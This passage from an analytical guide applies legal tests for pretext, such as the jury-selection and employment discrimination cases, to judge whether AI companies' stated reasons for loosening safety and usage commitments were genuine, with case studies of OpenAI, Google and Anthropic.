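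Next, the company should have a fair chance to explain. It has often done so already, because its official account serves as its answer at the second stage. If the observer has found something the account does not cover, they should send Larkfield the evidence with a precise question, such as "Had the chief executive read the third report when he approved the change?" They should allow reasonable time for a reply and publish it with the criticism. Holloway's case shows why the question should come with evidence, since a company can hardly answer someone's feeling that it is dishonest.

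In court, an employer who offers no reason at the second stage loses if the employee has proved the basic facts. An observer cannot treat a company's silence that way, because the company's lawyers may have advised it to say nothing. If Larkfield does not reply, the observer should treat its original explanation as its answer and report that the company declined to add anything.

Leaving the burden of persuasion with the critics may seem unfair, because Larkfield has all the documents. Employees have a right to demand evidence from their employers, and Holloway lost partly because he had not used it. An observer has no such right, so it is harder to show that a secretive company gave a pretext than that an open one did. Reversing the burden would not solve this, because an honest company often cannot prove what its executives were thinking either. It is fairer to state the result precisely.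 If a company has released nothing and its critics have not proved their case, an observer can conclude only that nobody has shown the stated reason was a pretext, not that the company was sincere.

The observer should not conclude that a stated reason was a pretext just because it was false. Larkfield's third report shows that its announcement was inaccurate. To show a pretext, the observer would also need evidence that the people who approved the change knew that the redundant tests were not their reason. An email in which the chief executive asks for a respectable argument would be strong evidence of that, even if it did not mention the launch. The observer could then conclude, as the Supreme Court did about Ross, that the stated reason was contrived, without claiming to know the real one. To conclude that Larkfield made the change because of the launch, the observer would need further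 evidence, such as a message complaining that the thirty days would let the rival go first.

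## Step five: check the reasons against each other and against similar decisions

An outsider will rarely see emails like those, but can still look for contradictions. Larkfield has probably explained the change more than once, and it makes other decisions to which the same explanation should apply. Courts have developed this kind of check most fully in jury selection, because a prosecutor makes many similar decisions in a few days and may have to explain each one.

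### When a new explanation is suspicious

In American trials, each side may remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from removing people this way because of their race. If the pattern of removals looks suspicious, the prosecutor must give a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether it is genuine.

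In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), a Texas prosecutor had said he removed Billy Jean Fields, a black man, from the jury pool because Fields would not vote for a death sentence if the defendant might be rehabilitated. Fields had said he could vote for one in that case. When the defence pointed this out, the prosecutor still rejected Fields, but instead of defending his claim he cited the criminal record of Fields's brother, which he had hardly asked Fields about. The Supreme Court said the new explanation "reeks of afterthought".

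The prosecutor in *Foster v. Chatman*, a Georgia murder case tried in 1987, changed his main reason for striking Eddie Hood, a black prospective juror. He first told the judge that his only concern was that Hood's son was about the defendant's age. At a later hearing he said the "bottom line" was Hood's church, whose members he thought were reluctant to impose the death penalty. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2016, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that even if the prosecutor had misspoken once, at least one of the two reasons should have survived scrutiny, and neither did. Constitutional Law Reporter (2016) quotes Roberts counting the "shifting explanations" among the evidence of discrimination.

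Employment law has a similar rule. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), the Fourth Circuit held that when an employer gives different reasons at different times, that is in itself evidence of pretext. But the Seventh Circuit emphasised in *Schuster v. Lucent Technologies* (2003) that the reasons have to conflict. An employer can add detail or a second, compatible reason without contradicting itself.

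For an AI company, the observer can start with the file of dated explanations and check what prompted each change. Suppose a reporter reveals the flaw listed in Larkfield's third test report, and Larkfield then says its real worry was outsiders leaking the model. Like the prosecutor in *Miller-El*, Larkfield has produced a new reason just as the old one failed. The new reason would be much less suspicious if Larkfield had mentioned leaks before anyone questioned the reports.

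The observer needs to rule out several innocent explanations. Larkfield's head of safety may have cared about redundancy and its head of security about leaks, in which case both answered honestly. Two interviewers may also have asked different questions. The observer should therefore compare statements by the same person where possible, and ask Larkfield whether it still stands by its first reason. Roberts's check is also useful. If Larkfield's security team had recorded two leaks from outside testers, the late reason would have some independent support.

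### The juror who was kept

A company can avoid having to change its reasons later by giving many at the start. Foster's prosecutor gave eleven reasons for removing Marilyn Garrett, another black juror. Roberts tested them by checking whether the prosecutor had also removed white jurors to whom they applied.

The prosecutor said Garrett, at 34, was too young. But he had not struck eight white potential jurors under 36, according to The New York Times, and two of them served, including a 21-year-old. He also objected that Garrett was divorced, but he had accepted three of the four white potential jurors who were divorced. He told the court that Garrett was a "questionable" juror whom he decided to strike at the last minute. But notes from the prosecution's file, which came out long after the trial, had her on a list of "definite NO's", according to the UNC School of Government (2016).

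In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Court had no such list to rely on. The prosecutor said he struck Carolyn Wright, a black potential juror, partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as the defendant's father. He did not strike three white potential jurors who also knew many people involved in the case. The match was imperfect, since the store where the murders took place had once sued Wright over a debt. Justice Thomas stressed such differences in his dissent, but the majority in *Miller-El* had already refused to require identical jurors, because nobody could meet that requirement. The Court in *Flowers* relied on four facts together, including Wright's treatment, and did not decide whether any of them would have been enough alone.

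### Comparing one company's commitments

A comparator, like the juror who was kept, is a similar case to which the stated reason should apply equally. The closest comparators are usually decisions in the same framework. Suppose Larkfield also pays an outside firm to attack its computer network, and that firm's last four tests found nothing new either. If Larkfield dropped the biological-weapons tests because they were redundant, it had the same reason to drop the network tests. But it kept the network tests, which take two days and delay nothing because other work continues while they run. That suggests the thirty days mattered more than the redundancy.

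Before relying on this, the observer should check whether the two differ in any other way. Larkfield's insurer might require the network tests, or the tests might cost so little that nobody thought about them. A difference counts as an innocent explanation only if it could have mattered to the people deciding, and it is more convincing if they mentioned it at the time.

Keeping a commitment can also make a company look more sincere than it is. Flowers's prosecutor accepted one black juror. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Kavanaugh thought this might have been camouflage, a tactic the Court had also suspected in *Miller-El*. A company could similarly keep a conspicuous promise that doesn't constrain it. The best evidence of Larkfield's sincerity is therefore any commitment it kept that still slows it down or costs it money.

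### Comparing companies

Comparisons between companies can seem to show what pressure alone would produce. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* by Alex Turner, a former research scientist there. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted broadly similar terms. Anthropic refused and was labeled a supply chain risk in February, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. So the demand did not make refusal impossible.

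Google's reasons for accepting are harder to infer. Google signed in April, after seeing what happened to Anthropic in February, so the two companies did not face the same choice. Turner also points to Google's many other government contracts and its exposure in antitrust cases. Refusing one demand also doesn't show that a company is sincere about others. Anthropic had itself signed a Pentagon contract in July 2025, as had OpenAI, Google and xAI.

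There are also few companies to compare. The prosecutor in Foster's trial declined to strike eight white potential jurors who were about Garrett's age or younger. Of the twelve AI companies with safety frameworks, perhaps three or four compete closely enough to face similar pressure. If each of three rivals has an even chance of keeping a commitment for reasons of its own, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three will keep it. An observer who took this as proof that the fourth company had no good reason to weaken the commitment could easily be wrong.

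The companies also influence one another. When one relaxes a rule, the others gain a competitive reason and an excuse to follow, so four similar decisions may be little more evidence than one. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) counts eight companies in the classified-network agreements that the government announced on 1 May 2026, but that doesn't show that each company independently judged such agreements wise. Comparisons between companies are most useful for testing a specific factual claim. If Larkfield says that no developer can spare thirty days for outside testing, one rival that does so refutes the claim.

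### What else would follow if the reason were real

Jury cases also offer a test that doesn't require comparing one juror with another. A prosecutor who is truly worried about a juror's connections will ask about them. In *Miller-El*, the Court treated the failure to ask meaningful questions about a supposed concern as evidence that the concern was a sham. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Supreme Court Vacates Conviction in Mississippi Death Penalty Case* reports that the prosecutor in *Flowers* asked the five black jurors he struck a total of 145 questions, and the eleven white jurors who served a total of only 12. He questioned black jurors extensively on some subjects without following up on the same subjects with white jurors.

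An observer can generalise this by assuming the stated reason was real, listing what else the company would do if so, and only then checking what it did. The order matters because someone who already knows what the company did can make almost any conduct fit the stated reason.

Each prediction should also distinguish the stated reason from the suspected one. Larkfield would spend less on outside tests if it believed they were redundant, but also if it only wanted to launch sooner. Its treatment of a new kind of model is more revealing. Larkfield's record covers the models its staff already know, so it would still want outsiders to test an unfamiliar design if it were relying on that record, but not if it only wanted to launch a month sooner.

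A failed prediction can have an innocent explanation too. Organisations are inconsistent, and Larkfield's executives may not have considered the unfamiliar model when they wrote the rule. The observer should ask them about it, and treat the failure as stronger evidence if they refuse to make an exception even after learning of the gap.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

The same tests apply to OpenAI's usage policies, which govern what customers may do with its models, although these are not a safety framework. Until 10 January 2024, the policies prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept reported the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT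 for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

In the changelog, which is still part of its *Usage Policies* (2025), OpenAI says only that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". A spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He would not say whether the new rule covered all military use. In a later email he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Intercept apparently added this statement to its article on 16 January. OpenAI also told Verdict that it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such work.

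The national security reason is an addition to the clarity reason, because OpenAI could have wanted the DARPA work even if the old policy had been easy to read. OpenAI gave this reason after a reporter's questions but did not invent it to answer them. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* reports that the company was already working with DARPA. The two reasons are compatible, since uncertainty about what a ban covers is a problem of clarity.

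OpenAI's decision to keep its ban on weapons fits its stated reason less well. Brevity was as good a reason to drop "weapons" as to drop "military and warfare", but OpenAI kept "weapons". Felix said that weapons were a clear example of harm, which is reasonable if OpenAI was choosing examples for ordinary users, but does not explain why it dropped the separate ban on "military and warfare".

If OpenAI had made this deletion for clarity, readers should have been able to tell afterwards which military uses the company allowed. They could not, and Felix declined to say. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer The Intercept consulted, thought the old policy clearly prohibited military use, while the new one emphasised flexibility and legality. OpenAI could have settled its doubts about DARPA by keeping the ban and adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity.

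OpenAI's later work went far beyond cybersecurity tools. In July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) examined this contract and three others through a freedom of information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". By October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies listed national security among the areas where customers may not automate high-stakes decisions without human review, which implies that customers may use its models for national security. In 2026 OpenAI extended its Pentagon work to classified networks.

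*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract from early 2026 with a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this language and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Until it is clear whether the signed contract included the clause, the observer shouldn't count it against OpenAI. Even a signed clause from 2026 would reveal little about what OpenAI's leaders wanted two years earlier. The contracts show that removing the ban had large consequences, but OpenAI's plans may have grown over time, and nothing here shows that it had warfighting in mind in January 2024.

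Readability may explain the rewrite as a whole, but almost certainly not the removal of the military ban. OpenAI said it also wanted room for national security work, so its original explanation was incomplete and misled anyone who read only the changelog. But no public evidence shows that anyone used readability to hide the other reason. OpenAI disclosed that reason within about a week, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide it, though it might not have disclosed it if nobody had asked.

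### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google adopted its *AI Principles* in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed "AI applications we will not pursue", including weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed this list on 4 February 2025.

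The official account was Google's *Responsible AI*, a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. *Responsible AI* said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that governments and standards bodies now published common principles, and that there was a global competition for AI leadership. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing their values should help create AI that "supports national security". It never mentioned that Google had made and withdrawn a pledge about weapons and surveillance. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to the post, Fortune (2025) reports. This was a silent change by the definition in step one.

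In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), published ten days later, Hassabis argued that capable models were now widely available and that democratic values were under threat. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and said that Google's "values" and "intent" had not changed. In April he gave Perrigo (2025) much the same reasons in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He insisted that "Nothing's changed about our principles," and said that Google planned to focus its custom work on areas like cyber defence and biosecurity.

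Google does fairly well on the first test. The original post had already mentioned geopolitics and the spread of AI, so Hassabis was elaborating on those reasons. But his claim that nothing had changed, as Turner points out, cannot be true if he had helped remove the prohibitions. The most charitable reading is that he meant the principle of weighing benefits against harms, which survived. In the old text, however, Google applied that principle to technologies likely to cause overall harm, and separately listed weapons and surveillance as things it would not build. A reader who relied on his statement would have missed that difference.

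Google's conduct since then has been mixed. It signed one of the July 2025 contracts. TechSpot reports that a DeepMind executive told staff at a January 2026 meeting that the company was "leaning more" into national security work. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms. In April, according to The Next Web, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes terms that include limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But Google has no veto over how the government uses the models, and must adjust its safety settings on request. Turner notes that the limits are phrased as "should not", which he considers non-binding. *Google DeepMind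 Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) shows that employees were still leaving over the military work in October, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned.

| If this were true | Google would also | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI is now widely available, so withholding it achieves little | Sell general-purpose models but stay cautious about custom weapons | It sold classified access to Gemini and left the drone contest |
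| Democracies need help with cyber and biological defence | Take on that work, for which it did not need to remove the pledge | It removed the pledge and also agreed to much broader uses |
| Google's values and intent have not changed | Insist on enforceable limits on weapons and surveillance | It accepted stated limits without a veto |

The second row is the most informative. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the principles in 2018, he said Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity. A wish to defend democracies against hackers therefore cannot explain why Google removed the list. Google must have wanted at least the freedom to consider work that the list prohibited or put in doubt. Its broader aim of supporting national security could explain that. The post stated this aim but did not connect it to the pledge.

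We can't use the table to tell that aim apart from a wish for revenue, since both would lead Google to sell AI to the Pentagon. Google's exit from the drone contest is some evidence that money was not its only consideration, but $100 million is a small sum for Google. A better test would be how Google handled a contract that earned a lot but did little for democratic governments' security, or one that earned little but did a lot for their security.

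Google's stated reasons were probably among its real ones, because they stayed consistent and most of its later conduct fits them. But its official account was seriously incomplete, and the claim that its principles had not changed was false on any ordinary reading. The public evidence does not show how much commercial interest contributed to the change, or whether the people who approved the post left out the pledge in order to avoid attention.

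## Step six: examine the timing and the procedure

A company can explain a decision however it likes, but it has less control over the timing of surrounding events, and other people often know who approved the decision. The Supreme Court described how to use this kind of evidence in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977), a case about a Chicago suburb where 27 of the 64,000 residents were black.

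### Five kinds of circumstantial evidence

A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 homes there for people on low and moderate incomes, and expected the tenants to be racially mixed. The village allowed only single-family houses on the site and refused to change the zoning. The developer argued that the refusal was racially motivated. The Court named five kinds of evidence that could reveal such a motive, without claiming the list was complete.

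| Evidence | What the Court found | What an observer might find at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Historical background | The village had reserved the area for single-family houses since 1959. | Larkfield has twice before weakened a rule shortly before a launch. |
| Sequence of events | Little in the run-up to the refusal aroused suspicion. | The chief executive took up an old memo in the week the launch date slipped. |
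| Departures from normal procedure | The request went through the usual steps, and the planning commission held two extra hearings. | The board usually debates changes at a meeting, but approved this one by email. |
| Departures from the usual criteria | The village used apartments mainly as a buffer between houses and businesses, and this site had only houses around it. | Larkfield normally tries out a replacement before it drops a safeguard, but did not this time. |
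| Decision-makers' statements | Officials spoke almost entirely about zoning, although some residents had raised the issue of integration. | An executive complained in an interview about losing a month to testing. |

The developer lost this part of the case because the village had adopted its buffer policy long before the developer arrived and had applied it consistently. The Court added that the case would have been very different if the village had always allowed apartments on the site and suddenly banned them when it learned of the developer's plan. So the same ban can be innocent or suspicious depending on when the village adopted it.

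### When the plan came first

If an employer punishes someone soon after a complaint of discrimination, the dates may be the only evidence of a connection. An employee named Breeden sued a Nevada school district on 1 April 1997. On 10 April her supervisor told the union that she was thinking of transferring Breeden, and she made the transfer in May. But the district did not receive the court papers until 11 April, and Breeden did not dispute the supervisor's statement that she had not known about the lawsuit before then.

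In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled for the district, holding that employers do not have to suspend a planned transfer when they learn of a lawsuit, and that going ahead with something they were already considering is "no evidence whatever of causality". Breeden had also filed a complaint with a federal agency 20 months before the transfer. The Court noted that when judges accept timing alone as evidence of a link, they require the two events to be "very close" in time, and it cited decisions that had found gaps of three or four months too long.

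Lower courts differ on how much timing alone can prove. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Temporal Proximity Alone Enough for Causation in Retaliation Claims* describes a case in which an employer acted against an employee named Montell the day after she complained. The employer had a long written record of her poor performance and argued that it had already been considering her dismissal, but the argument failed. The blog advises employers to act consistently with such records. The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, holds that timing alone does not establish retaliation, according to FordHarrison's *Fifth Circuit Reiterates that Temporal Proximity, Alone, Does not Establish Retaliation* (2007).

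*The Misplaced Expectation of Close Timing in Retaliation Cases* (Mantell, 2022) argues that courts rely too heavily on close timing, because people may act on a grudge years later. Commercial motives can last just as long. Even if Larkfield had dropped the outside tests ten months before the launch, the launch might still have been the reason.

Breeden's case shows that the observer needs to know when the decision-makers learned of the pressure, which may be long before the public did. It also shows that if they were already planning the change by then, its timing may not be evidence that the pressure caused it. But the memo about Larkfield's redundant tests, which the chief executive ignored for a year, was not a plan under way.

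The defence is also weaker for AI companies than for the school district. Breeden's supervisor could not have planned the transfer in response to a lawsuit she knew nothing about, but Larkfield knew from the day it promised thirty days of outside testing that the promise would eventually delay a launch. Proof that it began the revision early would show that it wasn't reacting at the last minute, but it could still have wanted to avoid the delay.

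### Building the timeline

The observer already knows when the revision took effect and when the company announced it, and should now find out when someone first proposed it and when the people with the power to stop it approved it. The observer also needs the date on which the old rule would first have forced the company to do something burdensome. For Larkfield, that is the day the outside laboratory would have started its thirty days.

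Safety reports sometimes show when a company tested a model. The date of the first proposal is the hardest to find and usually comes from an employee's later account. If the observer knows only that an event happened between January and March, the timeline should give that range.

The observer then adds nearby launches, funding rounds, large contracts and government demands. It is best to decide beforehand which events count and how near they must be, because a busy company always has something going on. Suppose Larkfield has eight such events a year, scattered at random. The chance that a randomly chosen date falls in the thirty days before at least one of them is

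1 − (1 − 30/365)⁸ ≈ 50%

so finding a launch or a funding round soon after a revision means very little. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for example, appeared during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* allowed that it might have been coming that week anyway.

The date when the old rule would first have applied is more informative, because there is only one such date. If Larkfield had been equally likely to revise the rule on any day in the two years before it, the chance of a revision in the last thirty days would be 30/730, or about 4%. But this assumes that companies revise rules at random times, and they don't.

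### Why honest companies also change rules late

Nobody has to comply with a rule while the capability threshold attached to it is far off. Staff work out the details when a model gets close, and may then discover that the rule is impractical. For example, Larkfield might learn, while preparing for its first outside test, that the laboratory needs five months to get its staff cleared to handle the material. A company that has just found a rule unworkable will therefore often change it at about the same time as a company that wants to escape it.

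The company's explanation can help to tell them apart. A company that learned something by trying to comply can usually describe what it learned, as Larkfield could with the five months. If it could have given the same reason when it wrote the rule, the approaching deadline better explains the timing. The choice of remedy also matters. Larkfield could have dealt with slow clearances by postponing the first test and keeping the promise for later models. A company with nothing to hide can also mention the deadline itself: "We are making this change now because the rule would apply to the model we release next week."

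### The procedural record

The old version's amendment rules are the ones to check, because they governed the change. Since version 2.0, Anthropic's framework has required the company to update the public text before a change takes effect and to record "any differences" in a changelog. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison from October 2024, quotes this rule, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained it. Taken literally, the rule is demanding, and Zhu's count of silent changes suggests that version 3.0 fell short of it.

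The observer should record who proposed the change, who approved it and when, and whether any consultation the framework calls for took place early enough to affect the decision. It also helps to know who sat on the board. In May 2025 an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's "defined process" for changes, which includes board approval. But *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, and that Anthropic's website listed only four directors in all.

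It is harder to establish whether the company consulted its safety staff. Companies seldom publish internal objections, so the evidence usually comes from people who have left. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. If nobody there objects publicly to a change, that is slightly stronger evidence that staff had no objections than it would be at a company without such a promise, though people have many other reasons to keep quiet.

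Finally, the observer should note whether the company published a redline, and how soon. A departure from normal procedure is better evidence than compliance with it, because a company with a pretext can easily follow the usual steps. But a company revising its framework for the first time may have no normal procedure to depart from.

### Anthropic excludes more insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic was about to use the third level of its safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time. The security part of ASL-3 is meant to stop groups such as criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees from stealing a model's weights. Until then, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats it had to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined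 as people with lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or the ability to request temporary access.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 3.7 and warns that its next models may need ASL-3. |
| 31 March | Version 2.1 of the policy takes effect, with no announced change on insiders. |
| 14 May | Version 2.2 takes effect. |
| 22 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and activates ASL-3. |

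On its website, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". In the changelog, it based its reasons on the dangers that ASL-3 is meant to address. It argued that amateurs seeking weapons were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees would be capable of theft. It said the other danger, an AI system sabotaging the company from within, generally did not depend on theft.

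On 23 May the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He thought the definition might cover a large share of the technical staff. He added that outside criminals often break in through an employee's account, so a company unprotected against its employees may also be unprotected against criminals. He suspected that Anthropic had not met the old standard, since it would otherwise have had little reason to change it, though he acknowledged other explanations, such as temporary measures that met the standard but cost too much to keep up. He also had some sympathy for the argument about amateurs, and credited Anthropic with explaining its changes.

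The timeline supports some of this suspicion. Anthropic had started preparing the ASL-3 protections before it needed them, so it had time to notice a problem with the standard. None of its stated reasons depends on anything it learned between 31 March and 14 May, so they do not explain why it left the change out of version 2.1. The policy also allowed a company that wasn't ready to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, so Anthropic could have used those instead of changing the standard.

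The procedure looks better. Anthropic published a redline and recorded the change and its reasons in the changelog. *Activating ASL3 Protections* also said that Anthropic would keep working on protection against "more sophisticated insider threats", so the company was not treating the problem as solved. There is no public record of the board's discussion.

The wording came up again in November 2025, when Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that corporate spies at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take Claude's weights from their own data centres. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all the company's cloud environments, and later that the May update addressed the concern. Habryka estimated that the exclusion, read this way, covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others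 had expected 50 to 100. Another Anthropic employee, apparently Karnofsky, doubted that so many people at the cloud companies had authorised access to the weights. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean only people with such access, and did not know why the policy was worded more broadly, "even after asking around".

In his later post on version 3.0, Karnofsky recalled that some people had thought ASL-3 security was supposed to stop even technical employees with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had been aiming for a lower standard. This suggests that the approaching launch forced Anthropic to decide what its standard meant, and that it chose a version it could meet. Its argument about the dangers may still have been sincere, but its official account was probably incomplete, because Anthropic mentioned neither the launch nor the difficulty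 of meeting the old standard in the changelog.

An observer could ask Anthropic whether its security met the version 2.1 standard on 13 May 2025, and Anthropic could answer without revealing how its defences work. If its security did meet the standard, most of the suspicion would disappear.

### Anthropic tests less often

Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities at least every three months. Version 2.0, released on 15 October 2024, extended the interval to six months' worth of improvements made after a model's initial training. Anthropic kept a separate requirement to test again after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. On the day it released version 2.0, it also disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late.

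After working under the rule for a year, Anthropic said the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. That reason could justify a much longer interval, even though the dates alone make it look as if the company relaxed the rule because it had broken it. A three-day delay would justify only a few days' grace.

Anthropic supported its stated reason by admitting lapses that reflected badly on it. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, as one would expect from hurried work. Tests in one area had not been designed to show the safety margin that the old policy required. Anthropic said these lapses posed minimal risk, but outsiders might never have learned of them, or of the three days, if it had not disclosed them.

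A sceptic could reply that small, harmless failures are useful to a company that wants looser rules. Anthropic listed four shortfalls. It responded to one, the missing techniques, by tracking such gaps, and to the other three by changing or clarifying the policy. It replaced a fixed requirement for the safety margin with informal estimates because it did not think anyone could yet predict the margin reliably.

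Even so, the stated reason for the longer interval was probably real, because Anthropic could have extended the interval without admitting to anything. If it wanted time for better tests, its later safety reports should show more thorough testing as well as longer gaps between reports.

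## Deciding what to say when several motives were at work

Companies rarely make an important decision for a single reason. Larkfield's chief executive may have thought the outside tests were redundant and also wanted the thirty days back before the launch. If Larkfield announced only the first reason, whether it misled anyone depends on how much the launch influenced the decision. Courts often have to decide how much a hidden motive must matter before it counts, and they have adopted several standards.

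### Would the decision have been the same anyway?

In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board had declined to renew a teacher's contract. The board wrote that the teacher, Doyle, lacked tact, and it gave two examples: he had told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress, and he had made an obscene gesture to two girls in the cafeteria. The lower courts held that the Constitution protected the call to the radio station. They ordered the board to reinstate Doyle because the call had played a "substantial part" in its decision.

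The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. It worried that a teacher with a bad record could make his job safer by making a protected phone call that annoyed the board. Under the Court's test, Doyle had to show that the call was a motivating factor, which he had done. The board could then defend itself by showing that it would probably have let him go without the call.

*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) applied a similar test to sex discrimination. In 1982 Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, which put her candidacy on hold. Colleagues complained that she was harsh with staff, and the trial judge found that the firm had not invented these complaints. But one partner called her "macho", another recommended "a course at charm school", and the man who explained the decision to her advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely.

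Justice Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices, defined a motive by imagining that someone had asked the firm for its reasons at the moment it decided. If a truthful answer would have included the fact that Hopkins was a woman, her sex was a motivating factor. The firm then had to prove that the complaints about her manner would have led it to the same decision on their own. It could not win just by showing that the decision would have been justified.

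Congress later made the rule stricter for employers. An employee can now win by proving that discrimination was a motivating factor, and an employer who proves it would have made the same decision anyway can only reduce the remedy.

### But-for causes and contributing factors

The but-for test is whether the decision would have been the same without a given reason. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court adopted it for age discrimination. Jack Gross was 54 when his employer gave many of his duties to a woman in her early forties whom he had once supervised. The Court held, 5–4, that he had to prove the company would not have done this but for his age. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), also decided 5–4, it applied the same test to employees who say their employer retaliated against them for complaining of discrimination.

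*Mt. Healthy* and *Gross* both require a judgment about what the employer would have done without the alleged motive, but they place the burden of proof on different sides. If nobody can tell, the employer loses under *Mt. Healthy* and the employee loses under *Gross*.

Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Gross*, argued that the but-for test works better for physical causes than for motives. The test requires a jury to work out what an employer would have done if it had been thinking differently, and the employee usually knows less than the employer about what the employer was thinking. An outsider judging an AI company knows even less about the company's thinking than an employee knows about an employer's.

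Brennan also pointed out that if two forces push an object, and either would have moved it alone, a strict but-for test implies that neither caused the movement. Larkfield's directors might have dropped the tests for redundancy alone or for the launch alone. The but-for test would then lead to the absurd conclusion that neither reason had anything to do with their decision.

Congress chose a much easier test for whistleblowers at publicly traded companies. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, lost his job after telling his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he had to show only that his complaint was a contributing factor in his firing, not that UBS bore him any ill will. UBS could then escape liability only with "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired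 him anyway, a higher standard than showing that it probably would have.

A factor counts as contributing only if it helped cause the decision. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. In February 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, found this too loose and threw out his $903,300 verdict. The court explained that such a factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025).

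The Second Circuit's distinction is useful to observers. Approaching launches tend to influence AI companies, but that does not show that a launch influenced a particular revision of a safety policy.

### Which purpose was the main one?

The European Court of Human Rights takes a different approach. Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments from restricting rights for purposes the Convention does not allow. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), a former prime minister argued that Georgia had detained him before trial to remove him from politics, and had later used the detention to extract information from him.

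The court held that a government violates Article 18 if its main purpose in imposing a restriction is a forbidden one, even if it also has a real, permitted purpose. Merely hoping to gain something extra from a restriction imposed for a permitted purpose is not a violation. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the court, called this an entirely new standard.

The court did not accept that Georgia had detained Merabishvili mainly to keep him out of politics. It noted, for example, that Georgian courts had released many other former officials from his party on bail. But one night in December 2013, nearly seven months into his detention, officials secretly took him from his cell to the chief prosecutor, who offered to release him in return for information about another former prime minister's death and a former president's bank accounts. By then the original grounds for holding him had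 weakened. The court concluded that the main purpose of the detention had changed and Georgia had violated Article 18.

Georgia denied that the meeting took place, and Merabishvili had no direct proof of it. The court relied partly on weaknesses in the official investigation. For instance, officials claimed that the prison's camera footage had been deleted automatically after a day, but a deputy minister who had overseen the camera system said prisons kept footage for a month.

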